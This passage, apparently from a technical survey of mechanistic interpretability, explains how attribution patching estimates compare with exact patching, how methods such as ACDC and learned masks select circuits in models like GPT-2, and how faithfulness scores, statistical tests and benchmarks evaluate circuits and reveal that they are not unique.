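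The theorem covers sums of separate branches, but later layers of a transformer also combine branches nonlinearly. In the worked example with the 3XM term, M's conductance is 3.5, the same as its EAP-IG score, so the new weighting doesn't separate the two indirect effects either.

CEAP makes the selected circuits somewhat more repeatable. For each task, Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit on each subset, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Across two GPT-2 and two Pythia models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. They analysed each sentence pattern separately because different patterns led to different circuits. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five that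 Hanna and colleagues recommend, so the comparison does not show how CEAP performs with few steps.

The greater overlap did not consistently improve faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when every connection outside the circuit is corrupted. Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest that corrupting the excluded connections moves the network off the path along which CEAP scored them.

### How close are the estimates to exact effects?

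In an early check, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and, judging by the fitted line, were about twice as large as they should have been. They can still be useful for ranking connections. On indirect object identification (IOI), only six connections with scores beyond ±0.25 lay outside the circuit researchers had mapped by hand.

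EAP-IG approximates exact effects better than EAP in some respects. In Hanna and colleagues' six tasks, its scores correlated with the exact ones at above 0.8, always more strongly than EAP's. But its total error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all connections matched the exact ranking less well than EAP's did. It did better on roughly the top 50 connections, which matter most for a circuit. For subject-verb agreement, EAP scored the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, and its circuits failed completely until they had about 1,000 connections. EAP-IG avoided this failure. On IOI, however, circuits from either method levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

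Accuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control robots from images and instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. A good fit in one network therefore doesn't remove the need to check another. Within a single network, the noise that EAP adds also varies from prompt to prompt (covered in a later section).

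*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in attribution patching to the curvature of the whole network downstream of the patched unit. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the unit's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting only for the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Researchers had long suspected that the error came from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream by a measure of its size. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 small made attribution patching of the residual stream no more accurate.

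Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor series. For a single number, this term is ½ · (m₁ − m₀)² · F″(m₀), with F″ computed through the whole network. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one cut the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. The correction does not help in the saturation example if the patch is made in a single step, because the curvature at m = 3 is also zero and the estimate is still 0. The correction takes one forward and two backward passes. Patching one unit exactly takes a single forward pass, so the correction saves compute only when the same passes serve many units.

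Relevance patching (RelP), which Arora and colleagues used to find their agreement neurons, computes the gradient differently. It multiplies the same change in activation by a gradient from a modified backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, but special rules replace the ordinary derivatives of the nonlinear steps in the backward pass (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

A few exact measurements can also correct many estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that on a single prompt, the errors of many units have the same sign. Its method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of units exactly and shifts the estimates for all unmeasured units by the sample's median error. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the units with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the average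 error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same compute was used only to measure the units with the largest estimates.

The gains were larger for average effects over many prompts, because the method tends to misjudge the same units in the same way from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2, four units accounted for 80% of the error. Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on a few calibration prompts and subtracted them from the averages for new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% without exact patching of the new prompts, but the calibration saves computation overall only in analyses of a few thousand prompts or more.

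## How is a small set of mediators selected?

The units with the largest individual effects may not form the group with the largest combined effect, because units can duplicate each other or work only in combination. Finding the best group exactly is infeasible in any network of realistic size, so researchers use approximate searches, which differ mainly in how many joint effects they measure.

### The problem stated formally

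Let E(S) be the change in the output when the input stays clean and every unit in the set S takes its corrupted value. This is the natural indirect effect of the whole set. If T is the total effect (taken as positive) and q is the share to be explained, such as 80%, the task is to find the smallest S with

E(S) ≥ q · T.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) mainly search for the set of at most k units that has the largest effect.

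Researchers who study circuits usually corrupt everything outside S, rather than S itself, and look for the smallest S that preserves the model's output. The two tests select different sets when units are redundant. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit needs only one of them, but destroying the behaviour requires corrupting both.

A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible sets. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ sets, of which about 770 trillion contain exactly ten heads. A better algorithm can't remove this difficulty in general. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as units. One problem it considers is finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input. It proves that many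 versions of this problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Keeping the network shallow does not help, and many of the problems are also hard to approximate. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may still be easier to search.

### What "smallest" can mean

Most algorithms aim for a weaker kind of minimality because the true minimum is hard to find. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a toy network to distinguish four grades of minimality. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its output is the exclusive-or (XOR) of six units, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The units are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. Equal units cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

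| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular unit breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single unit breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of units breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | v₁ |

In the set v₁, v₂, v₃, the units v₂ and v₃ are unnecessary because their effects cancel. Testing single removals misses this, since removing only one of them leaves the other's effect uncancelled.

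Stronger guarantees of minimality require more tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and a binary search over them finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 15 tests. Trying to remove each connection once takes 32,491 tests. Repeating that pass until no single connection can be removed can take about a billion tests, and guarantees only that the circuit is locally minimal.

A single pass guarantees subset-minimality if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding units to a working circuit never breaks it. Ordinary tests are not monotonic. For example, suppose three units contribute 5, 2 and −2 to an output of 5, and a circuit passes if its output is within 1 of 5. The first unit passes alone, but adding the second raises the output to 7, which fails.

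Hadad and colleagues make the test monotonic by requiring the circuit to match the network for every input and every replacement value in a continuous range. They can then search for the smallest circuit using "blocking sets", groups of units whose removal breaks every circuit. A working circuit must contain at least one unit from each blocking set, so the smallest set of units that does this is the smallest circuit. In small image classifiers, they searched for blocking sets of up to three units, which gave a lower limit on circuit size. The one-pass circuits sometimes matched this limit. The method depends on software that proves properties of networks, and this software cannot yet handle large language models.

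### Top-k and greedy addition

Vig and colleagues used the two simplest search methods. Top-k measures each unit's effect separately and selects the k units with the largest effects. Greedy addition starts with the strongest unit, then repeatedly adds whichever unit raises the joint effect most. Choosing ten of 144 heads requires 144 patched runs per prompt with top-k and 1,395 with greedy addition. For neurons, Vig and colleagues used top-k and added 96 at a time to save computation.

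Suppose four units, A to D, all go from 0 to 1 when the input is corrupted, and the output is Y = 5 · max(A, B) + 3C + D. A and B are redundant because either one alone adds the full 5. The total effect is 9, and the single effects, from changing only A, B, C or D, are 5, 5, 3 and 1.

| Size | Top-k | Joint effect | Greedy addition | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | A | 5 |
| 2 | A, B | 5 | A, C | 8 |
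| 3 | A, B, C | 8 | A, C, D | 9 |

Top-k selects B second, even though B adds nothing once A is in the set. Greedy addition measures B again after selecting A, finds a marginal effect of 0, and selects C instead.

Greedy addition fails when units work only in combination. If min(A, B) replaces max(A, B), A and B each have an effect of 0 alone, so the search picks C and then D, for a joint effect of 4, although the best pair, A and B, has an effect of 5. To reach 80% of the total effect, greedy addition needs all four units, when A, B and C would be enough. Starting with all four units patched and removing the least useful one solves this case, because it discards D and leaves A, B and C, with an effect of 8.

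### Removing connections one at a time

The best-known removal method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works on connections:

1. Start with the whole network on the clean input, and order the units from output to input.
2. At each unit, take one incoming connection and replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted input.
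3. Measure the KL divergence between the output of the full model and that of the remaining circuit. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the unit's other incoming connections, then move to the next unit.

ACDC tests each connection in the circuit that remains after earlier removals, so it removes one member of a redundant pair and then keeps the other because the first is gone. Which one survives depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues test connections from later layers first, so if two connections into the same unit are fully redundant, the one from the earlier layer survives. In one of their experiments, changing the order changed the result.

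The threshold τ limits the increase in divergence from each removal but not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, a hundred removals could together raise the divergence by almost 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead compares τ with the whole divergence of the pruned circuit, which does cap the total. The same τ can therefore give circuits of different sizes under the two rules.

On the Greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was less dependable in other tests. On two small transformers compiled with Tracr, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but poorly when it replaced them with values from corrupted inputs. On IOI, it matched the circuit found by hand less well when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric instead of the KL divergence.

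ACDC is slow because each test depends on the result of the previous one. Ranking connections by the previous section's gradient scores takes far less computation, but it amounts to top-k selection with estimated effects. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy in models with more than 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. The comparison does not separate the benefit of exact measurement from the benefit of retesting after each removal.

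### Learned masks

A third approach searches over all units at once by gradient descent. Each unit or connection gets a number z between 0 and 1, and the network uses the blend

z · (clean value) + (1 − z) · (corrupted value).

The network's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the z values to minimise

KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ · (approximate number of units kept).

The first term rewards matching the full model, and the second penalises size. A larger λ gives a smaller set. Because the number of units kept changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, and training uses a smooth approximation instead. After training, each z is rounded to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method, Subnetwork Probing, to this form. Edge Pruning, which Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a mask over connections.

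Rounding can undo the optimisation. A mask full of values near 0.5 may work well as a blend, and much worse once half of its entries jump to 0 and the rest to 1. Yan and colleagues designed their method, PGB-CT, to avoid this. In their notation, m = 1 means that a unit takes its corrupted value, so the mask marks the units to patch. The loss is

1 / (1 + E(m)) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ),

where E(m) is the average effect of the patch over the dataset. The first term falls as the effect grows, and stays between 0 and 1 for any positive effect, which keeps the gradients stable when a probability ratio becomes very large. The second term favours small sets. The third is largest at m = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it penalises undecided entries. The two penalties together push an entry towards 1 if it is above (1 + λ₁/λ₂)/2 and towards 0 if it is below. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.001, the tipping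 point is 0.55.

The algorithm starts every mask entry at 0.5 and updates the mask on small batches of prompts while gradually increasing both penalties. After each pass through the data, it counts the entries above 0.5 and stops when there are at most k. In tests on GPT-2 small, removing the λ₁ term prevented the algorithm from reaching a small set, and removing the λ₂ term weakened the effect of the sets it found.

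Desiderata-based component masking, an earlier method by Xander Davies and colleagues, uses the raw effect as its reward and has no term penalizing undecided mask entries. Yan and colleagues report that it often failed to produce a set of the requested size in their experiments, which tested a competing method.

They compared PGB-CT with top-k, greedy addition and the best of 1,000 random sets on the gender-bias data of Vig and colleagues and on 200 factual prompts. The table gives the proportional effect on the bias ratio from patching 10% of the attention heads. They did not run greedy addition on the larger models because it would have taken too long.

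| Model and data | Top-k | Greedy addition | PGB-CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Winobias | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| GPT-2 medium, Winobias | 0.374 | 0.391 | 0.381 |
| GPT-2 XL, Winobias | 0.523 | – | 0.546 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Winobias | 0.279 | – | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Winogender | 0.450 | – | 0.366 |

In the GPT-2 models, top-k does only a few per cent worse, which fits the earlier finding that heads contribute to gender bias almost independently. The Llama results vary much more, and in one case top-k does better. PGB-CT has a clearer advantage in speed. On GPT-2 medium and Winogender, it took 1.6 minutes, compared with 2.8 minutes for top-k and almost six hours for greedy addition.

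Sets with nearly the same effect can have quite different members. For GPT-2 small on Winobias, the sets chosen by PGB-CT, greedy addition and top-k differed in effect by at most about 5% at any set size. But the heads chosen by PGB-CT had a Jaccard index of only 0.64 with those from greedy addition and 0.44 with those from top-k.

The selected set also depends on which units are candidates. When Yan and colleagues searched over heads and individual neurons together, the algorithm chose almost only neurons, which outnumber heads by 24,576 to 384 in GPT-2 medium and have a stronger combined effect. They then treated all the neurons in a layer as one unit, an MLP block. With this grouping, a search for ten units in LLaMA-13B on simple arithmetic returned eight heads and two MLP blocks.

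### Thresholds, negative effects and loose ends

The number of units selected depends largely on the threshold, which is the share of the total effect they must reach. In the example with Y = 5 · max(A, B) + 3C + D, one unit is enough for 50%, two are enough for 80%, and three are needed for 95%. A claim that "three units mediate the behaviour" therefore means little unless the threshold is also given.

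A search that maximises the effect, or that looks for the smallest set reaching a given share of it, leaves out mediators that oppose the effect. Suppose that a fifth unit, E, lowers Y by 2, so the total effect is 7. A and C together have an effect of 8, or 114% of the total, but reproducing the total exactly requires A or B together with C, D and E. ACDC with KL divergence tends to keep units like E, because it penalises any change in the output, including one that increases the effect.

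This matters in practice, since Yan and colleagues found that about half of all heads or neurons lower the measured effect in every model they tested. PGB-CT's sets of neurons (again, coordinates of the MLP output) had effects far larger than the total effect. In GPT-2 small, patching at most 10% of the neurons multiplied the bias ratio by about 1,300, compared with about 113 for the full change of input. In GPT-2 medium, patching at most 5% had an effect of 68 million, compared with a total effect of 116. The ratio scale exaggerates the gap, but even in logarithms the effect in GPT-2 medium is almost four times the total. These neurons can change the output strongly, but their effect isn't a share of the input change's effect, because the input change also activates the neurons that reduce it.

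Approximate scores can even have the wrong sign. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that make a model translate from English to French. Some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects lowered the logit of the correct word when changed one at a time.

Circuits made of connections can also contain dead ends. Suppose a connection into unit B has an effect of 5, which leaves B through 50 connections with effects of 0.1 each. A threshold of 1 keeps the connection into B and drops all those out of it, so the kept connection no longer reaches the output. One can delete such dead ends, but this does not restore the missing effect. One can also prevent them by growing the circuit backwards from the output and adding only connections that lead into a unit already included. However, backward growth may reach B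 late or never, because each connection out of B has only a small effect.

### Selection for a single prompt

A set selected on a whole dataset reflects what the prompts have in common. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) instead look for the connections behind the answer to a single prompt. This is harder because errors in gradient scores partly cancel only when they are averaged over many prompts. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 1,000 connections selected on the full IOI dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on that dataset. Circuits of the same size selected on individual prompts recovered less than 50% on their own prompts.

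Circuits from reworded versions of a prompt sometimes worked better on the original prompt than its own circuit did. Wu and Barez turned this into a method called Best-of-N:

1. Write several paraphrases of the prompt, nine in most experiments.
2. Score every connection with EAP-IG, separately for the original and each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit of the chosen size from each set of scores.
4. Test all the circuits on the original prompt and keep the best.

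The measure of success was how close the circuit's output came to the model's. An exact match gave a result of 1, and overshooting was penalized as much as falling short. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, circuits with 5,000 connections (1.3% of the model's total) averaged 0.6 in Llama 3.2 1B. Circuits selected using scores from the original question alone needed about 200,000 connections, or 52%, to do as well. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases did not help, so the benefit comes from trying several circuits and choosing between them.

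That choice also inflates the result, because the same prompt is used to select and grade the winner, so the score can only rise with more paraphrases. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared circuits of 500 connections from the prompt, its substitutes and the whole dataset, and only 66 connections were in all of them. They take this as evidence of a shared core, but it also means that most of each circuit depends on the wording. A separate test supports the selection. In 32 prompts with strong gender bias, they used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in the best and the worst circuit. Switching these features off reduced the bias by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst.

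### Sparse mediators in statistics

Statisticians face a similar problem when a treatment may act through any of thousands of genes or chemical marks on DNA. They usually start from two equations. With X as the treatment and Mₖ as candidate mediator k,

Mₖ = aₖX + + noise

Y = cX + Σ bₖMₖ + + noise.

The indirect effect through candidate k is aₖbₖ, so a mediator must both respond to the treatment and influence the outcome. Screening discards candidates that are only weakly associated with the treatment or the outcome. Penalised regression then fits the remaining coefficients with a penalty on their absolute size (ℓ1), which sets many of them to exactly zero. A joint significance test accepts a candidate only if both aₖ and bₖ differ significantly from zero.

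In *GAHMN* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues fit both equations with generative neural networks and add an ℓ1 penalty to each. In simulations with 1,000 people and 500 candidates, of which three were true mediators, the estimated effects were 0.77, 0.35 and 1.63, against true values of 0.8, 0.4 and 1.6. But one candidate that responded to the treatment and did not influence the outcome got an estimated effect of 0.043, with a 95% interval of 0.029 to 0.055 that wrongly excludes zero. On real data from Chinese companies, with 94 financial indicators as candidates, the new method selected 17 mediators, while two older methods selected 29 and 32.

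The theory behind the method requires several conditions:

- only a small share of the candidates have non-zero coefficients;
- the outcome depends linearly on the mediators, though background variables may act nonlinearly;
- the candidates are not too nearly copies of one another (the restricted eigenvalue condition);
- the penalty shrinks in proportion to √(log p / n), for p candidates and n observations.

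Under these conditions and some technical ones, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distribution of the generated data converges to the true one. This is weaker than a guarantee of selecting exactly the right mediators. Such a guarantee normally also requires the mediators' effects to be large enough to distinguish from noise.

Neural networks violate these conditions in ways that more data cannot fix. In the four-unit example, A and B always have the same value, so the data contain no information about how to divide a coefficient between them. The restricted eigenvalue condition excludes this case. The term max(A, B) also violates linearity once an intervention gives A and B different values.

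The second equation also treats the mediators as parallel routes, but units in a network feed into each other. If an early head affects the output only through a later one, a regression that includes both gives the early head a coefficient of zero and drops it, even though patching that head would change the output.

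## How is a mediator set tested, and is there only one?

Researchers test a mediator set by ablating everything outside it to see whether the behaviour survives, and by ablating the set itself to see whether the behaviour disappears. The results depend on the type of ablation and on how researchers average the scores. Different sets can pass the same tests even if they share few connections.

### Four requirements

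A mediator set is *sufficient* if it produces the behaviour with everything else in the network ablated, and *necessary* if ablating it destroys the behaviour. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any member would make it insufficient. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), also wanted a circuit to be *complete*: removing any group of its units should affect the circuit and the full model equally.

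These requirements can conflict. Suppose head A or head B alone is enough to produce the behaviour, and a third head, C, does nothing.

| Set | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | yes |
| A, B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A, B, C | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose two units, A and B, can each do the same job in a model. A search for the smallest sufficient set returns A and misses B. Removing A then breaks the circuit but not the full model, so the circuit is incomplete. Fully checking completeness requires testing every group of units in the circuit, and the number of groups doubles with each added unit. Many researchers instead ablate the whole circuit and check that the rest of the model, called the complement, performs at chance. Some papers call this test "completeness", but it only tests whether the circuit is necessary.

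### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves. Let m be the outcome, such as a logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. The usual normalised score is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the fully ablated model has a logit difference of −1. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 then scores (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

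The score has no upper or lower limit. A circuit with a logit difference of 4 scores 1.25, which can happen if the circuit leaves out units that oppose the right answer. A circuit with a logit difference of −2 scores −0.25, so it does worse than the fully ablated model. Such a circuit may include the opposing units but leave out the ones that support the right answer.

Scores can also be extreme when the two reference values are close together, because the formula then divides by a small number. Wu and Barez give three examples from multiple-choice questions about marketing. They measure the outcome as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and they use the corrupted question in place of full ablation.

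| | Model, original question | Model, corrupted question | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

(The outcomes are rounded, so they do not reproduce the scores exactly.) In Question 2, the model does better on the corrupted question than on the original. The circuit does worse than the model on both, yet scores above 1. In their main experiments, Wu and Barez therefore used

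1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1),

which stays between 0 and 1. It gives 0.68 for Question 2 and 0 for the other two. The limit hides some information, since a circuit that far exceeds the model and one that fails completely both score 0.

### How ablation and averaging change the score

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got results from below 0% to above 100%. They used the original score, which is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, without subtracting the fully ablated value.

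Wang and colleagues described a circuit of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place. When Miller and colleagues ablated the excluded connections instead, scores rose substantially. When they ablated at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. They consider this worrying because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position or replaced activations with values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages.

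The order of averaging matters too. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging each prompt's percentage, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. On the IOI circuit, averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while differing from it on many individual prompts.

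The type of ablation also determines which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer that Tracr compiled from a known program. The model uses the connection from the input to its attention head only for token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so the connection is unnecessary by that test, but replacing it with zeros erases the positions, which makes the connection essential.

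ACDC seemed to do poorly on Tracr models when it used corrupted inputs because Conmy and colleagues had compared its circuits with the connections needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the connections needed under the same ablation that ACDC used, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly, as did two other methods.

For IOI, zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation leaves that behavior in place and tests only how the model chooses between the names. Without a description of the ablation, readers cannot tell from a faithfulness score which of these tasks the circuit performs.

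### Hypothesis tests and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements into three strict statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other (between 40% and 60% of the time).
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network are unrelated to those of the full model.
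- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing most connections from paths added at random.

Shi and colleagues tested two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had found by hand. The Tracr circuits passed all three tests. Two of the hand-found circuits came from very small transformers. The one for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, the IOI and Greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the Greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

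A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when its departure from the ideal is not significant, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a poor circuit would pass, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

A circuit can fail these tests and still be more faithful than random circuits. Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, built from random paths between input and output. The IOI and Greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

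In the complement test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the network. But when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or Greater-than circuit also did more damage than ablating the whole model. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern for IOI, where the remaining heads shift the output towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed. Greater damage therefore does not always mean a better circuit.

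### Comparing search methods on a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard benchmark for circuit-finding methods. It covers four language models and four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple questions about colours, and school science questions. Each method produces circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, so the result does not depend on one threshold.

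The benchmark separates two goals that researchers often mix. The circuit performance ratio is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, and it is higher for circuits that help the model perform the task. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, and it is lower for circuits that behave like the model, including its opposing units. The two goals call for different circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching of connections achieved a performance ratio of 2.30 and a distance of 0.02. These scores must come from different series of circuits, because an average faithfulness of 2.30 implies an average gap of at least 1.30.

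The table shows the circuit-model distance, where lower is better. The last two rows are later results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
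| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Filtering out connections with unstable signs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the clean and corrupted inputs, did best overall among the original methods. Circuits of whole units did badly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a unit's outgoing connections towards the circuit's size. Exact patching was surprisingly unreliable. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time is a poor way to predict the effect of removing many together.

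High faithfulness did not guarantee that a method found the right connections. The benchmark measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others in a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. EAP-IG scored 0.71, but exact patching scored 0.28.

The competition brought modest improvements. Averaging the scores of four methods raised the performance ratio on IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team resampled the data and discarded connections whose effect changed sign. Arad and colleagues report that this gave some of the lowest distances, but on colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B its distance was much worse than EAP-IG's (0.45 against 0.14).

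A second part of the benchmark compared methods for locating a single variable. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from examples, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary coordinates.

### Several explanations of a small network

A benchmark can rank circuits, but it can't show whether the best one is unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check every candidate. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard.

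Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two inputs. They enumerated the subnetworks and looked for those that matched the full network on every input. For each match, they listed the logic gates that its neurons could represent. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and checking every group of neurons that might carry out each step.

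Neither approach gave a unique answer. Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, and each did so in several places. These explanations are incompatible because they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but disagree about the steps or their location.

Méloux and colleagues describe several possible responses. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. They could also adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The paper's experiments use tiny networks, so they do not show how much ambiguity remains in a language model.

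### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such ambiguity in GPT-2 small. They call a circuit ε-faithful if its accuracy is at most ε below the model's. A model shows *strong non-uniqueness* on a task if two ε-faithful circuits have a Jaccard index of at most τ, where τ is much smaller than 1 but has no fixed value.

To find such pairs, they learn a mask over connections by gradient descent. The training objective rewards circuits that are accurate and small, and whose complement fails. After finding one circuit, they search again with an added penalty for reusing its connections. They test each circuit by setting all other connections to zero.

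On IOI, this produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Across eight other language tasks, the index was between 5.1% and 11.0%, with accuracies above 91%. In 20 IOI searches, only 11 connections occurred in every circuit, while 7,382 occurred in at least one.

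Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to implement a task rather than the only mechanism. In their view, the alternative circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which are mostly inactive until another head fails.

### Are these circuits really independent?

The complement test suggests that the two IOI circuits are not independent mechanisms. Removing either one lowers accuracy to about 46%, close to chance. Removing the smaller circuit takes out only 96 of the larger one's connections, so the larger circuit would keep working if it were independent. Either those shared connections are essential, or the larger circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

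Evidence suggests that some shared connections are essential. The twenty circuits had 11 connections in common, whereas twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have none. Those 11 alone gave an accuracy above 90%. From them, Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three connections that scored 86.7%, and removing these three from the full model lowered its accuracy to 31.2%. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so it can be very low even when two circuits share the connections that matter most.

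Chen and colleagues reply that none of the three is essential. Removing any one left the full model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The search also found accurate circuits without the chain when it treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

The chain also shows how easy the accuracy test is to pass. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 of layer 10 and then to the output. In the full model, this head makes the right name less likely. The chain omits the inputs that direct the head's attention, so the head probably attends equally to every earlier position. If it suppresses each name it reads, it suppresses the repeated name twice as much, and the other name scores higher. The chain would then be solving the task by counting names, which is much simpler than the method Wang and colleagues described.

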